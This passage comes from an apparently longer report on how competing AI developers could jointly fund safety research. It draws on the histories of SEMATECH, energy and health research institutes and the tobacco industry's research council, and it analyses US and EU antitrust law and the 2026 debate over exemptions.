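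If the equal-members formula held exactly, a saving of 1.4 percent of sales would make *θ* about 0.086. With government matching, each $1 a member paid in would then replace about $0.17 of its own research and about $2.40 of research across all 14 companies. Members would therefore have the same incentive to free-ride as A, B and C, which is why Irwin and Klenow argue that this kind of consortium needs compulsory minimum dues.

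Developers can spend less on research and still learn as much. If A, B and C each spent 4 a year building the same test for dangerous capabilities, they could build it once for 4 and save 8. Measuring additionality only by spending would count this saving as a loss, even though all three developers would still have the test.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the accounts do not show. The comparison also cannot detect an effect on the whole industry. Research spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent of sales among non-members after 1988, and only from 10.5 to 11.4 percent among members, so part of the apparent fall comes from the increase among non-members. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all 14 current and former members, but only five replied. Three reported no change in total research spending and two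 reported a reduction.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of Irwin and Klenow's results. Irwin and Klenow had reported a fall both when they weighted all companies equally and when they gave more weight to companies with more assets. When Flamm and Wang repeated the calculations, the fall remained at about 1.5 points with weighting by assets but almost disappeared with equal weighting. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors.

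They then added 46 companies and extended the period to 1998, but the estimates still varied considerably depending on which companies, years and method they used. They conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they have little confidence in the estimate and do not think it can settle whether the subsidy was justified.

Sharing research could also lead companies to do more of their own. Flamm and Wang imagine two companies that must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting a final project that only one of them can use. If the full cost is too high, neither company begins. Sharing the preliminary work halves each company's cost for it and may make both final projects worthwhile. Webre likewise concluded in 1990 that consortia complement companies' own research more than they replace it. For AI developers, a shared method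 for inspecting models might encourage each one to study its own models more closely.

### Two energy institutes under competition

The Gas Research Institute had a steadier source of money than SEMATECH. From 1978, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission let American interstate pipelines that joined the institute add a surcharge to the price of carrying gas, to fund research that would ultimately benefit gas customers. Pipelines could choose whether to join, but the customers of those that did had to pay the surcharge. By the early 1990s, a surcharge of 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet supported a budget of $200 million a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*.

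This worked as long as pipelines could pass the whole surcharge on. As competition increased, they had to discount their prices to keep customers, and the surcharge began to come out of their profits. FERC let United Gas Pipe Line drop the surcharge at the end of 1991. ANR Pipeline soon asked to do the same, praising the research but saying that competition had forced it to cut its rates. The institute and other pipelines feared that more pipelines would leave and asked FERC to help find another source of funding.

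The institute first proposed a surcharge that would change with the gas market, as Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market* reports. FERC later proposed a permanent surcharge for core research, meaning work that benefited gas consumers in general. That proposal met opposition, and the parties negotiated a gradual reduction instead. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* gives the amounts.

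| Year | Industry funding under the settlement | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million | Core and other projects |
| 1999 | $132 million | Core and other projects |
| 2000 | $98 million | Core and other projects |
| 2001 | At most $70 million | Core projects only |
| 2002–2004 | At most $60 million a year | Core projects only |

The last of these limits was 70 percent below the $200 million budget of the early 1990s. After 2004, all funding became voluntary. By then the institute had merged with another gas research organisation to form the Gas Technology Institute, which raised money from companies and government agencies for a range of projects.

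The reason for the first departures is unusually well documented because the pipelines gave it to their regulator. They blamed competition, but they had an interest in doing so, because it made their request look less like an attempt to save money. The later figures are weaker evidence of what members would have chosen to pay, because the settlement limited the funding.

AI developers already compete for customers, as the pipelines came to do in the 1990s. If A added the cost of the fund to its prices and C did not, some of A's customers might switch to C. A mandatory charge on every developer would avoid this, but FERC's experience suggests that exempting even one company could lead others to ask for exemptions.

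Electric utilities long operated as monopolies in areas protected from competition, Rezendes told Congress in *Implications for Electricity R&D* (1998). A utility therefore lost little when another used the same research. Utilities paid voluntary dues to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), founded in 1972, for a broad shared research programme, and regulators generally let them recover the dues from customers.

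As states prepared to open electricity markets to competition, utilities turned to projects that would quickly improve their own competitive position and whose results they could keep to themselves, according to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring*. Fleishman's *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending* cites GAO's finding that utilities cut their research funding by about 33 percent from 1993 through 1996. Much of this reduction came before customers could change suppliers, so the prospect of competition may have been enough to prompt it.

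The 33 percent figure covers all research funded by utilities and does not measure how much EPRI lost. Federal spending on electricity research was also falling for budgetary reasons, which suggests that competition was not the only pressure on research funding. GAO considered the economic consequences unclear because the benefits of research are hard to measure.

During the 1990s, EPRI increasingly let members pay for individual programmes instead of all of them. This helped it keep utilities that wanted only part of its work, but it also let members stop paying for long-term research without leaving the institute. A, B and C direct their own contributions under a stricter rule, because each must still spend 10 on something the deed allows. If they could also choose how much to spend, each would have the same reason to stop funding Q as to leave the fund.

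### The Health Effects Institute

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle manufacturers founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. Each side agreed to pay half, and the companies split their half by vehicle sales. American law required manufacturers to show that their emission controls did not create an unreasonable health risk, so they needed research that the EPA would believe. The EPA also needed research that the industry could not easily dismiss.

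An independent board governed the institute, and the sponsors did not vote on projects. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists chose and supervised the studies. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviewed the results and published its comments with each report. The institute published findings whether or not they suited the sponsors.

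Its best-known test came from a dispute over research that it had not originally funded. In 1993, a Harvard team reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set a new limit on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential.

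The institute arranged for an independent team led by Daniel Krewski to examine the records of this study and of a larger one by the American Cancer Society. In 2000 the team reported a difference between the cities of 28 percent and broadly confirmed both studies. It also found that the risk varied with education and that sulphur dioxide might explain part of the effect in the larger study. The EPA kept its standard. Some critics continued to demand public access to the data, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict the use of studies whose data were not public.

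The institute also corrected research it had funded. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that the default settings of a statistical program had inflated their estimate of how daily particle pollution affects deaths. The institute organised a wider reanalysis and published the results in 2003. The correction reduced the estimated effect by between a third and a half, depending on the method.

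These cases are good evidence that a jointly funded body can publish findings its industry sponsors dislike. They are weaker evidence that the separate committees made this possible, because there is no similar institute that lacked such committees and faced the same disputes. The regulator's role may have mattered just as much. A carmaker that withdrew would still have had to satisfy the EPA, whereas an AI developer that left a voluntary fund might face no such demand. Developers could divide the work the same way, with one panel choosing projects and another, with access to confidential model data, reviewing the results.

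### The tobacco industry's research council

American cigarette companies had a research fund with a scientific board. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to support research into tobacco and health. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped them create the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The companies financed it largely in proportion to their market shares.

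The tobacco industry's research council had a board of respected outside scientists review grant applications, and it funded researchers at well-known universities. Much of their work was sound. But the first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, favoured heredity and other explanations for cancer, and many grants supported basic biology that could not show whether cigarettes caused disease. The council could point to this research as evidence that the question remained open.

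From the 1960s, the industry's lawyers also helped choose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board's normal review. Some of these supported scientists who might testify for the companies in court or before Congress. Even if the board judged applications honestly, it had no control over these grants.

The evidence for this account is much stronger than the evidence about why companies left SEMATECH. Lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of the tobacco companies' internal documents public, and a 1998 settlement with American states required the companies to close the council. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking and had used the council to do so.

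The fund lasted for more than 40 years, so the fact that members stay does not by itself show that a fund is succeeding. Its members agreed on what they wanted from the research, and the people it harmed had no vote. A, B and C could likewise work together without dispute while financing good research on distant or uncontroversial questions and avoiding tests that might delay their own products. To make this harder, the deed could require all grants to go through the same board, let that board choose questions as well as projects, and bar the developers' lawyers from approving research or publication.

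### Where the comparison with AI developers is weak

The semiconductor and electric power industries had more companies to share the cost of research. SEMATECH started with 14 members, and dozens of utilities supported EPRI, so one departure seldom threatened the whole programme. Only a few developers can build the most advanced AI models. If three of them formed a consortium, two could decide a vote, while a majority of SEMATECH's founding members would have required eight companies.

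AI research changes much faster than research in these industries. SEMATECH required members to commit for four years and give two years' notice before leaving, and the Gas Research Institute had seven years to adjust to the end of its surcharge. The Health Effects Institute published its reanalysis three years after the EPA set the disputed standard. In three years, AI developers would have replaced the models that a study examined, perhaps several times, so their fund would need faster reviews.

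The greatest difference between a chip consortium and an AI safety consortium is in what members do with the money they save. According to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the chip consortium's final report, its board expected shared work on manufacturing to free members' resources for product design and innovation, which was one of the benefits for chip makers. If three AI developers saved money by building one safety test together instead of three separately, and spent the savings on capability research, they would know no more about safety than before and would have less time to learn.

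## What competition law allows

Chip makers could form SEMATECH because American competition law lets rivals cooperate on many kinds of research. A, B and C could probably pay for most safety research together too. Some of the terms that would keep their fund going carry more legal risk than the research itself.

### Conduct illegal in itself and conduct judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves (*per se*), mainly agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. A company can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

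Joint research usually falls under the rule of reason, and A, B and C would have a good case. None of them would finance Q on its own, so their agreement produces research worth 54 that would not otherwise exist, and they still compete on their models.

The fund's safety purpose would be a weaker defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competitive bidding by engineers would lead to unsafe work. One antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits. The developers would do better to show that the fund produces more research or more reliable products than to argue only that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

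The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules. State attorneys general and private companies can also sue, and a private company that wins can normally collect three times its loss.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed this law in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the Act, courts must judge a research joint venture by its effects. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who successfully sues them over the notified work can recover only actual damages. A fund that cost a rival 5 would then owe 5 instead of 15, plus interest and legal costs. The members have to file within 90 days of signing their agreement and within 90 days of a change in membership, so they would need to report C's departure.

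The Act covers experiments, the testing of techniques and the exchange of research information. Felstead expects it to protect developers that design red-teaming methods together or share ways to measure a model's robustness. They should sign a formal contract, because the Act's rule that conduct is judged by its effects applies to companies "making or performing a contract".

The Act does not make a venture immune, and a court can still find that it does more harm than good. Its protection also excludes several activities:

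- exchanging information about costs, sales or prices that the research does not reasonably require
- most agreements about how members market or distribute their products
- dividing a market between competitors
- requiring members to do other research, or forbidding it, unless this is necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results

Because of the last exclusion, the Act would probably not cover one of the safeguards for additionality, a promise among A, B and C not to cut their in-house safety work. That would not make the promise illegal, and a promise to do more research should be easier to defend than a promise to do less. But the members would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law and pay triple damages if they lost.

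An agreement to slow development carries much more legal risk because it may count as a restriction on output. The law firm Holland & Knight concludes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the Act only partly protects such agreements. A fund could accidentally create this problem if it required every member to contribute computing power that it would otherwise use for capability research.

### The European Union's rules

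European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 exempts many research agreements in advance, including those in which companies pay someone else to do the work. According to a passage that Felstead quotes, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A fund would fit this description better if its members contributed expertise and access to their models as well as money.

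The regulation requires that all parties have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. Competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent when they sign. The leading AI developers might well exceed this limit, depending on how regulators defined the market. They would then have to justify their specific agreement, though it would not automatically be illegal. An agreement also loses the exemption if it limits the parties' output or stops them from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

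Developers may struggle to persuade European regulators that AI safety calls for less competition. *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026) reports the opposite view, as its title indicates.

### Which terms of a fund are risky

No court has ruled on a safety fund run by competing AI developers. The table applies the general rules to terms that A, B and C might adopt.

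| Term | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | C pays a larger share of the research budget | C pays A and B to hold back their own research or products |
| Exit penalty | A deposit that offsets the gain from free-riding | A joint refusal to do business with a former member |
| Membership | Open criteria, or results that anyone can use | Excluding rivals from tests they need to sell their models |
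| Access to results | Publication, or licences on equal terms | Withholding a method that has become an industry requirement |
| Choosing projects | Sharing known weaknesses and ways to fix them | Sharing release dates, prices or investment plans |

C can most safely compensate A and B for moving the money to Q by paying more towards the research, which has an obvious legitimate purpose. A direct payment to A and B would be especially hard to justify if they also had to stop developing P in their own laboratories, because C would then be paying rivals to do less research. The agreement should leave A and B free to finance P themselves.

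The members also could not copy the Gas Research Institute by agreeing to add the same surcharge to their prices. The pipelines could do this because they had a federal regulator's permission. Felstead considers a similar case, in which developers promise not to undercut one another so that they can afford safety research, and warns that a court could treat the promise as price fixing despite their good intentions.

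Whether an exit penalty is legal depends on the law of *ancillary restraints*, which are restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. According to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia want courts to accept such a restriction only if the collaboration reasonably needs it. In the original example, A and B could defend making C forfeit 4 for each year it left early, the amount it would gain by free-riding. They would have trouble justifying a penalty above 9.33, which would trap C even if the money went to P.

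A deposit also has to satisfy contract law. American courts generally enforce a payment that estimates the loss from a broken agreement but not one meant as a punishment. When C leaves, A and B together lose 12 a year, so a forfeit of 4 is well below their loss. In a real fund, the remaining members might find their loss very hard to prove. Jointly refusing to do any business with C would be far riskier than keeping its deposit, because a court could treat the refusal as an illegal boycott.

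Companies may usually choose their research partners, so excluding smaller developers from the fund is not unlawful in itself. The legal risk depends on what those developers lose. If the fund publishes its results, they lose only a vote in how it is run. The risk would be greater if the planned Standards Authority required a test that only the fund's members could use, because the members would then control something their rivals needed.

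If developer C leaves a joint research venture with developers A and B, antitrust law does little to stop A and B from withholding findings from C. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act expressly allows a venture to keep its work proprietary and license the results.

Information exchange is the hardest risk to avoid, because members need to know something about future models to choose useful projects. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis published by Mondaq, describes specific weaknesses, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to share. It places discussions of model capabilities, release timing and investment in training closer to the legal limit. Even a technical test can reveal commercial plans if it uses an unreleased model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models but used only public ones.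 Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies could also have been protecting trade secrets.

### How an independent administrator helps

An administrator with no stake in the developers can collect confidential information from each of them separately. It could calculate contributions, negotiate access to models and ask each developer what research it needed, without showing the answers to the others. An independent scientific board could then choose the projects, so the developers would not have to compare their plans.

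In a group of three, a member can learn a lot about its competitors from a few figures. Suppose contributions are proportional to revenue. If A knows that the budget is 30 and its own bill is 15, it knows that it has half of the group's revenue, and it can use its own revenue to work out the combined revenue of B and C. The administrator could reduce this problem by using old figures or placing members in broad revenue bands.

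Using an administrator does not make an illegal agreement legal. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others have to pause some of their work. Felstead warns that this arrangement could amount to a coordinated restriction on output, although independent, objective tests would strengthen the case for judging the arrangement by its effects. An administrator that passed one developer's release plans to another would create a similar danger.

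Setting up a separate non-profit does not solve the problem either. The attorneys general argue that a venture's legal form should not determine how closely courts examine it. They would look at what the members agreed to do and who really made the decisions.

### Felstead's case for clearer rules

In a 2025 paper, Felstead accepts that most joint safety research would probably survive a legal challenge. But Felstead is concerned that developers may avoid lawful cooperation because an investigation would be expensive and damaging even if they won. The paper includes several ways for Congress and the antitrust agencies to reduce this legal uncertainty.

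Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to protect pauses in development. The pauses would have to respond to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, and follow a transparent process with a time limit and a review. Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about frontier-model risks from antitrust law, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill along these lines.

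The agencies could act without Congress. They issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines created a "safety zone" for joint research if at least three independent rival efforts remained. Felstead doubts that this threshold would help leading AI developers, because if three of five joined a fund, only two would remain outside it. Felstead recommends new guidelines that either explicitly protect joint AI safety research or confirm that the agencies will judge it by its effects.

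Felstead makes the same case to policymakers in a 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Felstead adds that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. Felstead also suggests that the 2015 cybersecurity law might already cover some exchanges of safety research.

There is little evidence that antitrust law has prevented safety research. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer rules, which shows that it was concerned, but the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project began without an exemption. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also been discussing safety for several weeks. Legal uncertainty could matter more for a fund with large annual payments and penalties for leaving. Such a fund would benefit from guidance on ancillary restraints, which the state attorneys general have also requested, but would not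 need protection for pauses.

### The cartel charge

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, responded the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* Gomez accepted that AI needs safety rules but called the leading American laboratories "a cartel by any other name" because they wanted to write the rules and decide how fast the technology progressed.

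Gomez compared their plans to the American credit-rating system. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating firms without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms for their ratings, and 25 years later there were still only three recognised firms. The firms later gave their highest rating to securities backed by risky mortgages, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

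Cohere's charge fits an agreement to slow development much better than a research fund, because developers that pay for research and publish it are not restricting what anyone can sell. But the rating firms' history is relevant if a fund's tests become compulsory, since the members might then control who can enter the market. That danger is real even though Cohere competes with the companies it accuses and has a commercial interest in opposing their plans.

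None of the three companies appears to have answered Gomez directly. Two days after the post, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane also compared their work to safety cooperation in the airline industry. His statement weakens the case for an exemption but does not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants the public and government to develop solutions in consultation with industry.

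### What American authorities have said since September 2026

Ferguson said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies work together.

Two days later, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He said the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, and said none had asked. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies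 had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition.

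Apparently, neither Congress nor the antitrust agencies had issued an exemption or specific guidance for joint AI safety work by mid-November 2026. In February, the agencies began asking for comments on a replacement for their 2000 guidelines, and they were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as guidance on how companies should use the technology and comply with existing law.

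A, B and C could ask the Justice Department for a *business review* without waiting for general guidance. In a business review, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has recently resumed this practice. The department can decline to answer, and a favourable letter would not prevent it from changing its mind or stop a state or a private company from suing. The developers would have to describe their proposal in detail, so they should settle the contribution formula, exit terms and rules for sharing information before they apply.
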